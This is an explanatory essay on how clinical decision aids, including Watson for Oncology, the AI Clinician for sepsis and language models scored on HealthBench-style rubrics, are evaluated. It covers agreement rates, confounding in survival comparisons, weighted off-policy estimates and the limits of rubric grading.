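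Prentice's test is probably too strict for everyday use. The guidance *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes his criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that researchers have found the condition hard to confirm from a single trial, partly because trials are too small. Statisticians have since pooled several trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Agreement could pass this easier test even though it fails Prentice's. Showing this would take a series of trials that measured both agreement and outcomes, but Wu and colleagues found few studies of decision aids that looked at outcomes at all.

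### Where specialists are scarce

The case for relying on agreement is strongest in hospitals with no specialists. An aid that agrees with leading experts 93% of the time may not help those experts, but it may do much better than a general doctor who sees a few cases a year. Somashekhar's team and some of the Danish oncologists made this argument for Watson.

The aid's results can fall short of the experts' by at most the disagreement rate, so the aid must beat the local doctors if the experts beat them by more than that. In the earlier example, the experts' choices led to 800 survivors per 1,000 patients and the aid's to at least 760. If the local doctors' own choices would lead to 740, following the aid would save at least 20 more lives. If they would lead to 780, following the aid might lose up to 20 lives or save up to 50. These conclusions assume that the matches are exact, that the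 rate holds for the local patients, and that the treatments work as well there as at the experts' hospital, despite differences in surgery and nursing.

So the argument depends on how much better specialists' choices are, and agreement studies don't measure this. McNamara and colleagues came closer than most by testing the program on doctors with and without expertise in breast cancer. They wrote up the cases of 88 postmenopausal women with breast cancer seen at a large cancer center in New Jersey. Three of the center's breast cancer specialists and ten of its oncologists who mainly treated other cancers chose treatments for a selection of these cases, then chose again after seeing Watson's options. With the options, the doctors also saw data from a company called Cota on how doctors across the United States had treated similar patients and how many of those patients had survived. The table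 gives the share of choices that Watson rated green or amber.

| Doctors | Choices | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer specialists | 78 | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Specialists in other solid tumors | 105 | 75.2% | 91.4% |
| Specialists in blood cancers | 234 | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| All non-specialists in breast cancer | 339 | 75.5% | 95.3% |

McNamara and colleagues concluded that Watson improved the novices' decisions. But they scored every choice by Watson's own categories, so the rise from 75.5% to 95.3% shows mainly that the novices took its advice. Novices who followed bad advice from a different program would have scored just as well if the study had used that program's categories.

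The specialists' results offer some independent support. Without Watson, the novices chose a treatment that it rated red in 24.5% of cases and the specialists in 10.3%. The specialists had no need to agree with Watson, so some of the novices' red choices were probably mistakes that it corrected. With Watson's help, however, the novices chose red treatments in only 4.7% of cases, less than half as often as the specialists. Allowing for differences in the cases that each group saw, the novices seem to have accepted some advice that the specialists would have rejected.

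When the specialists reviewed all 88 cases without help, seven patients accounted for 59% of their red choices. For a 77-year-old with a small tumor, Watson recommended chemotherapy and two specialists chose hormone treatment alone. For an 85-year-old whose cancer had spread to five lymph nodes, Watson recommended hormone treatment and all three specialists chose chemotherapy. Seeing Watson's options did not change their minds about these seven cases. One of the three had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, and she chose Watson's green options 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the other two. The difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if Watson had learned one hospital's habits.

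A better test would have measured how often the novices' choices matched the specialists' for the same patients, before and after the novices saw the program's advice. The researchers had the data for this comparison. It would still have measured only agreement, but it would have shown whether the advice moved the novices toward the specialists' choices or only toward the program's.

The comparison may also have made the unaided novices look worse than they would in practice, because they had less time than usual to look up guidelines. McNamara and colleagues fairly point out that an average oncology visit lasts less than 30 minutes, but a doctor can also look things up or phone a specialist between visits. Several of the researchers worked for IBM or Cota.

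The study also weakens the argument that doctors will catch bad advice. After seeing the program's options, the specialists changed their decision in 6.4% of cases and the novices in about 39%. A sensible doctor who knows little about a disease will defer to an aid that seems more reliable than their own judgment, and this is how the aid is supposed to help. But it also means dangerous advice is most likely to reach patients at the hospitals where the aid could help most.

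### What a high rate and a low rate each justify

If an aid's recommendations exactly match the specialists' choices in a high share of a hospital's own recent cases, the hospital can expect the aid to rarely change a treatment. This limits the harm the aid could do, which makes it easier to defend trying it on real patients in a trial, but it limits the possible benefit equally. An aid that agrees with the specialists 99% of the time can raise their patients' survival by at most one percentage point, though it may still save the specialists time.

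At a hospital without specialists, a high agreement rate measured elsewhere makes the aid worth testing. It justifies following the aid's advice only if there is good reason to think specialists' choices would lead to much better results than the local doctors' choices, and if someone has checked for dangerous advice in the cases where the aid and the specialists disagreed.

A low rate means that following the aid's advice would change many patients' treatment, with unknown results. That is a good reason not to follow the advice yet, but it does not show that the advice is bad. In Copenhagen, where agreement was about 30%, the bound was about 70 points wide in each direction and ruled out almost nothing. The hospital was still right to drop the program, since it had no evidence that changing most of its treatments would help patients.

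A low rate is also a reason to find out why the aid disagrees. In Qingdao, IBM could have removed about half of the mismatches by adding one drug combination. An outdated version or careless data entry would be almost as easy to correct. When the aid and the doctors disagree about which treatment is better, as in Copenhagen, more agreement studies won't settle the question. The hospital needs evidence of how patients fare on each treatment.

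## Comparing patients whose treatment did and did not match

Hospital records include who died and when, so researchers can compare the survival of patients whose treatment matched an aid's advice with that of patients whose treatment did not. Two Chinese hospitals made this comparison for Watson for Oncology, and a team led from Imperial College London made a similar one for a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. All of them found better survival where the treatment matched. This can happen even if the aid's advice is no better, because the patients whose treatment did not match may have been sicker.

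### Gastric cancer in Qingdao

Tian and colleagues followed 235 gastric cancer patients, 128 of whom had matching treatment, until the end of January 2019. By then 70 had died. Matched patients survived for an average of 30.0 months and unmatched patients for 16.4. Most patients were still alive, so both averages are estimates that depend on the length of follow-up.

The team also calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how fast patients die in two groups. The abstract gives a ratio of 0.312, meaning that at any given time matched patients were dying at about 31% of the rate of unmatched ones. It lists this ratio as adjusted for other differences between the groups, but in the results table 0.312 is the unadjusted ratio and the adjusted one is 0.374, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.220 to 0.634. That is still a bigger difference than most cancer drugs achieve, and Tian and colleagues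 took it as support for the safety and effectiveness of using AI.

They also reported no significant differences between the groups at the start. But the unmatched patients tended to have more dangerous cancers:

| Characteristic | Matched (128) | Unmatched (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage I or II | 21.1% | 8.4% |
| Stage IV | 28.9% | 37.4% |
| Most extensive spread to lymph nodes | 37.5% | 52.3% |
| Poorly differentiated tumor, which tends to be more aggressive | 77.3% | 86.0% |
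| Aged 70 or over | 32.8% | 24.3% |

The unmatched patients had the advantage in age, and the matched patients had it in the other characteristics in the table. A nonsignificant test result is a poor reason to dismiss these differences, because a test on groups this small can easily miss a difference that affects survival.

Adjusting for stage, tumor differentiation and one genetic marker moved the ratio only slightly closer to 1, so recorded stage explains little of the gap. The rest could come from the treatments or from differences the adjustment left out, such as general health and how far the cancer had spread within a stage.

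Much of the survival gap between matched and unmatched patients seems not to have come from the treatments. Of the 107 unmatched patients, 55 received S-1 plus oxaliplatin, a combination that Watson could not recommend. Tian and colleagues consider it about as effective as one that Watson did offer. If they are right, the mismatch cannot have shortened those patients' lives. Suppose the 55 had lived as long as the matched patients, 30.0 months on average. The other 52 would then have had to average about two months to bring the average for all unmatched patients down to 16.4. The calculation is rough, but two months is hard to believe, especially since 11 of the 52 had recovered enough on drugs to have surgery. Either the combination is much worse than the team thinks, or the patients who received it were sicker than the matched patients.

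The results differed by stage. Among the 122 stage III patients, matched patients survived longer, which is the best evidence in Watson's favor. Among the 77 stage IV patients, there was no significant difference (P = .25), although a moderate benefit could go undetected in a group that size. For stage II, the results section reports a significant difference and the discussion section reports none. The discrepancy hardly matters, because there were only 23 stage II patients, and the width of the confidence interval implies that only about one of them had died.

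### Colorectal cancer in Wenzhou

Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, made the same comparison for 175 patients at a hospital in Wenzhou. Watson matched the tumor board for 117 of them, counting both its green and amber options as matches. The hazard ratio for unmatched compared with matched patients was 2.784, with a confidence interval of 1.264 to 6.135. The abstract gives the upper limit as 6.315, apparently with two digits swapped. The inverse ratio, for matched compared with unmatched patients, is 0.36, almost the same as in Qingdao.

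Agreement fell steadily as the cancer became more advanced:

| Stage | Patients | Matched | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 24 | 21 | 87.5% |
| II | 73 | 55 | 75.3% |
| III | 58 | 32 | 55.2% |
| IV | 17 | 8 | 47.1% |

In the table, 40 of the 116 matched patients had stage III or IV cancer, compared with 35 of the 56 unmatched patients. The unmatched group would therefore have died sooner even if Watson's advice had been worthless.

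Mao and colleagues call a mismatch an "independent" risk factor, which implies that they adjusted for stage, but their text does not list the factors they adjusted for. They explain that some patients went without chemotherapy because of other illnesses, weak support at home or their own preferences, and that patients with advanced cancer may have chosen cheaper treatment, or given up on treatment, because they could not afford it. Illness and poverty can shorten a patient's life as well as cause a mismatch, and adjusting for the stage of the cancer does not remove their effect.

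Thirteen unmatched patients had received more chemotherapy than Watson recommended, and Mao and colleagues say their good results help explain why the difference in disease-free survival was not quite significant (P = .059). These patients may have been stronger or richer than the rest, but if the extra chemotherapy helped them, the doctors were right to depart from Watson's advice.

The team also built a chart that uses the stage and site of the tumor to predict whether Watson and the board will agree. They suggested using the chart to decide when to follow Watson where no board is available, and calculated the "net benefit" of doing so. But the calculation counts agreement as the benefit, so the result would be the same even if patients whose treatment matched died sooner.

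### A survival gap that treatment did not cause

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with early cancer and 100 with late cancer, and the choice of treatment doesn't affect anyone's survival. Among the early patients, 90% have a treatment that matches the aid's advice and 90% survive. Among the late patients, 50% have a matching treatment and 40% survive.

| Patients | Matched | Matched survivors | Unmatched | Unmatched survivors |
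|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cancer | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Late cancer | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| All | 140 | 101 (72%) | 60 | 29 (48%) |

Matched patients were 24 percentage points more likely to survive, although the aid's advice helped nobody. The gap arose because most matched patients had early cancer and most unmatched patients had late cancer. This is an example of confounding, in which something other than the treatment, here the cancer's stage, affects both the chance of a match and the chance of survival.

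Confounding can also make good advice look harmful. Watson sometimes agreed with doctors more often on later-stage cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports that in Shanghai it matched the board for 83% of stage II cases, 94% of stage III and 88% of stage IV. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, the Chinese study of advanced lung cancer, found 77.8% agreement up to stage III and 93.5% in stage IV. If agreement at the invented hospital were 50% for early cancer and 90% for late cancer, 58% of matched patients would survive, compared with 82% of unmatched ones. A hospital that trusted this comparison would wrongly conclude that following the aid's advice lowered survival.

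Comparing patients only with others at the same stage removes this error. In the table above, matched and unmatched patients then survive equally often. But the same problem can recur within a stage. Suppose half of the late patients are fit and half are frail. Fit patients match 70% of the time and have a 60% survival rate. Frail patients match 30% of the time, because doctors often spare them the strong treatment that the aid recommends, and have a 20% survival rate.

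| Late patients | Matched | Matched survivors | Unmatched | Unmatched survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 35 | 21 | 15 | 9 |
| Frail | 15 | 3 | 35 | 7 |
| All | 50 | 24 (48%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

The overall figures for late cancer are still 50% agreement and 40% survival, but survival is now 16 points higher among matched patients, even though treatment again has no effect. If the files record stage but not frailty, statistical adjustment cannot reveal the cause. The survival difference within stage III in Qingdao could have arisen this way.

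### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Intensive care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a program on the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital.

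They cut each record into four-hour periods and sorted the periods into 750 groups, called states, according to 48 facts about the patient. They divided the doses of each of the two treatments into five levels, including none, which makes 25 combinations. The program used reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the choices leading to the highest total reward. It received 100 points when a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 when a patient died. For each state, it recommends the combination with the highest expected reward.

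The team then tested the program on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. Deaths were lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the program would have recommended, and they rose as the doses moved away in either direction. Imperial College London announced the work under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, described mortality as lower "when prescribers followed the AI Clinician's suggestions". The prescribers could not have followed its suggestions, because the hospitals treated these patients between 2003 and 2016, before the program existed.

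*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) had already used such a graph, and interpreted low mortality where the given and recommended doses matched as a sign that its program's advice might be valid. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues tested that reasoning on 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They drew the graph for a related program and for two absurd ones, one that recommended random doses and one that never recommended any drug. Mortality was lowest near a dose difference of zero for all three, and the vasopressor graphs were indistinguishable. Three of the five people who developed the AI Clinician co-wrote this paper, which came out months before the AI Clinician's own.

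For the program that never treats anyone, the difference between the recommended dose and the patient's dose equals the patient's dose. Sicker patients receive more drugs and die more often, so deaths rise with the difference. The learned program's graph looks similar because most of its recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest doses that patients received. The AI Clinician has the same weakness. It recommended no vasopressor about 70% of the time, and in those periods the difference again equaled the patient's dose. Patients who received less than it recommended also died more often, but that may be because it recommended large doses for the sickest patients.

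In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a 2019 reply to another group of critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues pointed out a further flaw in their own graph. The graph used each patient's average gap, so a patient who received a liter of fluid too much and later a liter too little counted as a perfect match. Adding up the gaps regardless of direction gave a different result.

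Researchers make similar comparisons for alerts. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, describes a sepsis warning system at several American hospitals. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The review calls this rare prospective evidence that an alert can improve outcomes. This evidence is better than the AI Clinician's in one respect, because clinicians saw the alerts. But they decided which ones to act on, so the patients whose alerts they did not address may have differed from the rest.

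### When matched cases do measure the aid's value

Matched cases are enough if a lottery chose each past patient's treatment and the researchers know the odds it used for each patient. A patient's characteristics can then affect the match only through those odds, and the researchers can correct for them.

Let n be the number of patients, Y each patient's outcome, and p the probability that the lottery would give that patient the treatment the aid recommends. The estimate of the aid's value is

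value of the aid = (1/n) × sum of Y/p over the matched patients

Unmatched patients add nothing to the sum, but they still count in n. Dividing by p, the chance of a match, lets each matched patient also represent similar patients who did not match. Each matched patient represents two patients if p was 0.5 and about 1.1 if p was 0.9.

We can apply this to the 200 cancer patients if we suppose that a lottery gave early patients the treatment the aid recommended with probability 0.9, and late patients with probability 0.5.

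| Patients | p | Matched | Matched survivors | Survivors divided by p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cancer | 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 90 |
| Late cancer | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| All | | 140 | 101 | 130 |

The estimate is 130/200, or 65%, the same as the share of all 200 patients who survived. This is correct, because following the aid would have changed nothing, whereas the simple comparison gave a gap of 24 points. The formula can also detect a real benefit. If 50% of late patients survived on the aid's treatment and 30% on the other, there would be 25 matched survivors among them instead of 20. The sum would then be 90 + 50 = 140 and the estimate 70%, five points above the 65% who actually survived.

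A randomized trial meets these conditions because the investigators set the odds of receiving each treatment. In CAST, about half of the patients received a placebo. An aid that always recommended no drug would match the placebo group, so the estimated death rate under the aid would be that group's 3.0%.

In ordinary hospital records, treatment was not assigned by lottery, so researchers have to estimate p from how often doctors gave the treatment to patients with similar records. This works only if the records include everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome. In the example with fit and frail patients, a researcher who knew only the stage would use p = 0.5 for every late-stage patient. The 24 matched survivors would then count as 48 instead of 40, and the estimate would be 69%, so the aid would appear to save four patients in every 100 when it saved none.

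The direction of this error depends on the hidden facts. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) warns that doctors who know more about a patient than the program does may well get better results even if their estimated score is lower. Researchers can measure the error in a simulation by running the program's advice and seeing what happens. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simulation by Oberst and Sontag, who hid the patients' blood sugar and diabetes status while the program learned. The estimates from past cases were too optimistic, and when they ran the program's advice in the simulator, it performed poorly.

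### Why weighting fails for sepsis

Sepsis treatment is a series of decisions, which makes the weights much more extreme. Each patient's weight is a product over all the decisions:

weight = product of (probability that the aid would choose the action) / (probability that the doctors would choose it)

If the aid always recommends one action, a patient's weight drops to zero the first time the doctor departs from its advice. If doctors take the recommended action half the time, the chance that they do so in 13 periods in a row is 1 in 8,192.

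Gottesman and colleagues found that only 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test group, on average, had a weight above zero. Those patients' stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. With so few cases, researchers often divide by the total of the weights instead of by n, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces bias. By one such method, never giving anyone fluids or vasopressors seemed to be the best policy.

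In the cancer example, suppose doctors give a drug to all 100 late patients and to a random half of the early ones. The advice of an aid that always advises against the drug matches the treatment of only 50 patients, all of them early, of whom 45 survive. Dividing by the total of the weights gives a survival rate of 90%, although nobody knows how the late patients would have fared without the drug. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the same warning about critically ill sepsis patients and does not use weighted estimates.

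Komorowski and colleagues used a weighted estimate of this kind as their main evidence. On a scale from −100 to 100, the median value was 56.9 for doctors' decisions and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. They avoided zero weights by assuming that the program would take its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, but a patient's weight was still tiny if a doctor departed from the program's advice.

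The value of 84.5 is suspiciously high. If survival is worth 100 points and death −100, it implies that about 8% of patients die, or fewer after allowing for the program's small discount on later rewards. In the test hospitals, 16.4% died. According to the same paper, attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that lower sepsis mortality had all failed, so halving mortality by adjusting the doses of two existing treatments would be extraordinary.

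In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors in the AI Clinician paper's graph. They argued that the weighting ignored hard cases, so a program could improve its score by acting differently from doctors when patients were likely to die. They also rebuilt the system with 5,366 patients and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while the rebuilt system advised no treatment.

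Komorowski and colleagues replied that Jeter's team had built a different model, included only patients who received both treatments, used one-hour periods and picked out a single patient. These are fair objections to the reconstruction. They agreed that the weighting keeps only the healthiest patients under the no-drug policy, but denied that this affected the AI Clinician, which recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. That difference shows that the AI Clinician is not equivalent to the no-drug policy, but checking whether the patients who kept high weights under the AI Clinician were as sick as the others would require comparing the two groups.

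The program was also limited to treatments that doctors used fairly often. Still, in 237 of the 750 states, 5% or less of patients had received the recommended action, so the evidence there comes from few patients. Such rare actions can be dangerous as well as hard to evaluate. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), earlier critics had suggested that programs of this type may favor rare treatments for the sickest patients, because the usual treatments have poor results in that group and a few lucky cases can make a rare treatment look good.

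Komorowski and colleagues said from the start that the program needed prospective testing, and in 2019 they described it as a proof of concept, nowhere near ready for use. Later researchers have kept using the same kinds of evidence. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presented an AI Clinician II that outscored both the doctors and the first version, but its evaluation again relied on past records. By 2023, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, reliable benchmarks for such programs remained elusive. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports that departing from its program's advice was linked to a higher risk of death after statistical adjustment, and still treats this as a sign that the advice favors survival.

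Gottesman and colleagues recommend that researchers check how many patients substantially affect the result, and test programs whose advice stays close to what doctors already do. Such programs would leave more matched patients to learn from, but perhaps still too few. When they tested a policy that always recommended the doctors' most common action, only 167 of the 3,855 patients had received treatment that matched it throughout.

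## Scoring free-text advice against expert rubrics

The AI Clinician recommended one of 25 dose combinations, so a computer could check whether a patient's treatment matched the recommendation. Language models such as ChatGPT answer in prose, and an answer may recommend one treatment, mention another for patients who can't tolerate it, and warn about a drug the doctor hadn't asked about. Some evaluators ask experts how closely the whole answer resembles the tumor board's decision. Others have experts write a rubric, then have people or another language model check the answer against each criterion.

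### Language models against tumor boards

The 15 studies of language models in Wu and colleagues' review had between 10 and 171 cases each, with a median of 20. In nine of them, experts rated similarity on a scale, often from 1 to 5. Five recorded a plain match or mismatch, and one used graded categories. The reviewers rated none of the 15 as high quality, and every study they rated low belongs to this group. (Their tables show six low ratings, although their text counts five.)

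Three German studies each tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 20 breast cancer cases and found agreement with the tumor board of 50%, 35% to 50%, and 83%. With 20 cases, a result of 50% is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 27% to 73%. The studies may also have differed in their cases, their prompts or how strictly they defined a match. A doctor who read only one of them could form a very different opinion of the program from a doctor who read another.

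Larger studies give steadier figures. In a German study of 93 patients with five types of digestive cancer, ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with the board on 75% of the 16 stomach cancers and 60% of the 10 liver cancers. Over all 93 patients, the percentages imply 61 matches, or 66%. The largest study, of 171 prostate cancer patients in Switzerland, reported 93% agreement for ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. EasyOncology, which uses a decision tree and no language model, had reached 99% on prostate cancer. Perhaps prostate cancer decisions are easy to predict. The review does not give the share of patients who received the most common treatment, which would help to settle this.

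A reader learns even less from an average rating than from a percentage. In one study of 100 head and neck cancers, ChatGPT-4 averaged 4.65. The experts could have given every answer a 4 or a 5, or they could have given 91 answers a 5 and the other nine a 1, which averages 4.64.

The prompt matters too. The teams that studied head and neck cancer had to refine their prompts repeatedly to get advice that followed guidelines, and a Spanish team with 52 lung cancer patients got better agreement by adding guideline text to the prompt. Both are sensible ways to use a language model, but a team that refines its prompt on the same cases it later reports will overstate the model's performance on new ones. A doctor who types a question in their own words may also get different advice.

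Wu and colleagues also describe a study outside the 15, in which Dehdab and colleagues ran 138 soft tissue sarcoma cases through ChatGPT-4o. Experts rated its agreement with the tumor board as substantial, but they also found invented information and differences from the board in treatment order and choice of chemotherapy. An overall similarity rating can hide such mistakes, which is a good reason to score an answer piece by piece.

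### One answer, scored step by step

Experts might write four criteria for scoring advice about the woman with the breast tumor from the first section, whose tumor board chose hormone tablets alone. Three would add points, and one would subtract points for harmful advice. Paroxetine is an antidepressant that can make tamoxifen, a common hormone tablet, less effective.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
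|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends hormone tablets without chemotherapy | +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Says that a gene test on the tumor could change this choice | +6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Warns about the tablets' main side effects | +4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests paroxetine for hot flushes | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Score (total divided by 20) | | 70% | 60% | 50% |

The grader decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, adds up the points and divides by the most an answer could earn:

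score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

A match rule that compares only the main treatment would rate A and B equally, but B scores lower on the rubric because of the paroxetine.

The weights are also expert opinions. If the experts had set the penalty at −4, B would have scored 80% and beaten A. Answer C, which recommends chemotherapy as well as tablets, comes last under either penalty. If she would have lived longer with chemotherapy, C was the best advice of the three, but it missed ten points because it disagreed with the board.

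### HealthBench

OpenAI used this method on a large scale in HealthBench, a public test released in May 2025. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it. They wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, typically 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty. GPT-4.1, a language model, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum possible (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

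*ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test for Chinese medicine, reports that language models wrote most of HealthBench's conversations. It also criticizes HealthBench for not covering Chinese guidelines. Danish oncologists had the same problem with Watson. Writing more criteria doesn't solve it, because an answer that follows the wrong country's guidelines can still earn full marks.

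The test also compares models with doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, while doctors who wrote their own answers without help scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's newest models were outscoring the doctors. However, a 2025 survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, notes that the models' worst-case scores were about a third lower than their averages, and that the models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

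In April 2026 OpenAI reported results on HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench for questions that clinicians ask. It has 525 tasks. According to *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench*, a page by Corti, which sells a competing product, at least three physicians wrote and settled the criteria for each task over three rounds of review. About a third of the tasks came from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in the models. The scores below come from Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*.

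| Source of the answers | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

In July 2026 the highest score on LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects results, was 60.5, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Physicians scored less than half marks against criteria that other physicians had written. Their answers may have been poor, but a panel that spends three rounds on a checklist will also think of more points than one doctor would put in a reply to a colleague, who may already know many of them. The score measures how much of the panel's checklist an answer covers, which is reasonable to want from a reference tool. It doesn't show that patients would do better on the model's advice than on the doctor's.

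OpenAI built the test, ran its own models on it and used GPT-5.4 as the grader, so GPT-5.4 graded its own answers. The hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the models answer ordinary questions.

A long answer can meet more criteria just by mentioning more things, much as a long list of treatments is more likely to include the board's choice. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers the score of a 4,000-character answer by about six points. This improves on the Watson studies, none of which corrected for the length of the program's lists.

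### How far doctors and model graders agree

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with that of doctors and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. How reassuring this is depends on how well the doctors agreed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines their judgments on whether answers met the criteria. About 76% of these judgments were favorable, and two doctors judging at random at that rate would agree about 63.5% of the time (0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24). Agreement between graders therefore needs to be corrected for chance, just as an aid's agreement with experts does.

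In the same analysis, differences between lenient and strict doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and differences between criteria explained another 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 82%, so dropping the strictest doctors or rewriting a few vague criteria would not remove most of the disagreement. MYCIN's developers had the same difficulty with their specialists.

### Rubric scores as the endpoint of a trial

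Rubrics can also measure what doctors do with an aid's advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, in which doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases. The endpoint was a rubric score for their answers. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored higher but spent more time per case. Because access was assigned at random, the higher scores can fairly be credited to GPT-4. But the cases were on paper, so the trial could not show whether patients would have been better off. In an earlier trial by the same group, access to a model had not clearly improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

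A much larger study from autumn 2026, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues), has the same limit. It tested MedGPT Clinical Explorer, a program that compares possible treatments and lists what doctors must find out before choosing each one. Twenty senior physicians from six disciplines wrote six rules for each of 40 difficult cases, without seeing the program's answers. Then 250 physicians from 98 hospitals each wrote treatment plans for nine cases. They did three without help, three with reference material from the program's knowledge base and three with the program's report.

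A grader gives a plan 0, 1 or 2 marks on each rule. Most rules have a weight of 3, and those about reassessing the patient later have a weight of 2.

score = 100 × (sum of weight × marks) / (2 × sum of weights)

Suppose a case has five rules of weight 3 and one of weight 2, each scored out of 2. The weights add up to 17, so the maximum is 34. A plan that earns 2, 1, 2, 0 and 2 on the first five rules and 1 on the last has 3 × 7 + 2 × 1 = 23 points, or 68%. There are no negative marks, so if the third rule concerned safety and the plan did not address it, the score would drop by about 18 percentage points, the same as for leaving out the goal of treatment.

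| | Unaided | With reference material | With the program's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 100) | 53.4 | 61.1 | 66.3 |
| Plans that passed the all-or-nothing check | 44.1% | 61.3% | 70.2% |

The all-or-nothing check is a separate list of nine requirements for completeness and key constraints, and a plan passed only if it met all nine. The check makes up for some of the missing penalties, but the researchers warn that a pass does not establish clinical safety.

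About three-fifths of the improvement in the score came with the reference material alone. The program's own plans, written in the same format as the physicians', scored 19 points higher than those of physicians who had its report. The physicians may have left out good advice or rejected advice they thought wrong for the patient. Wang and colleagues can't tell, because they did not record which suggestions the physicians read, adopted or changed.

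Three language models did the grading, and checks on them gave mixed results. Two physicians who regraded 240 of the rules agreed with each other on 78%. Two surgeons judged each of 120 plans as a whole without seeing the scores, and the plans they found more acceptable tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.67, where 1 is perfect).

The most worrying result came when the researchers edited 36 texts to remove content that a rule asked for. Physicians checked that the deletions had worked. Under the formula, losing full marks on one rule should lower a score by 12 to 18 points, but the average fell by only 0.66 points, and 15 scores rose. Perhaps the deleted content survived elsewhere in the text, or the models gave credit for a generally thorough plan. Either way, a five-point difference between two groups of plans is hard to interpret if removing a required element barely changes the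 score.

In another exercise, the researchers changed the facts of some cases and asked whether the program's plans still met a set of requirements. The two physicians agreed with each other on 67% of the requirements, but each agreed with the models' majority verdict on only 40%. OpenAI's finding that a model grades about as well as a doctor may not hold for plans with conditions and fallbacks.

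Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't cover every reasonable plan and that they did not measure benefit to patients. They had follow-up records for 34 of the 40 patients, and scores also rose among patients who later died or got worse. This doesn't show whether the plans would help, since none of these patients had received treatment based on them. All 40 cases had been used in developing or evaluating the program, so the program may do less well on new ones. Nine authors work for the company that makes it, though they took no part in the scoring.

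### One set of orders, three scores

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, scored the same advice in three ways. Their program, Decision2Care, gives a probability to each option on a list and orders tests and treatments by fixed rules, without writing prose. They used the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital to compare it with an older system run with three language models.

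They measured how many of the treatments on a rubric each system ordered. Then they gave another language model the guidelines and asked it whether each kind of drug order followed them. Finally, they compared each system's drugs with those the hospital had given on the first day, using the F1 score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Precision (P) is the share of the system's drugs that the hospital also gave, and recall (R) is the share of the hospital's drugs that the system also ordered.

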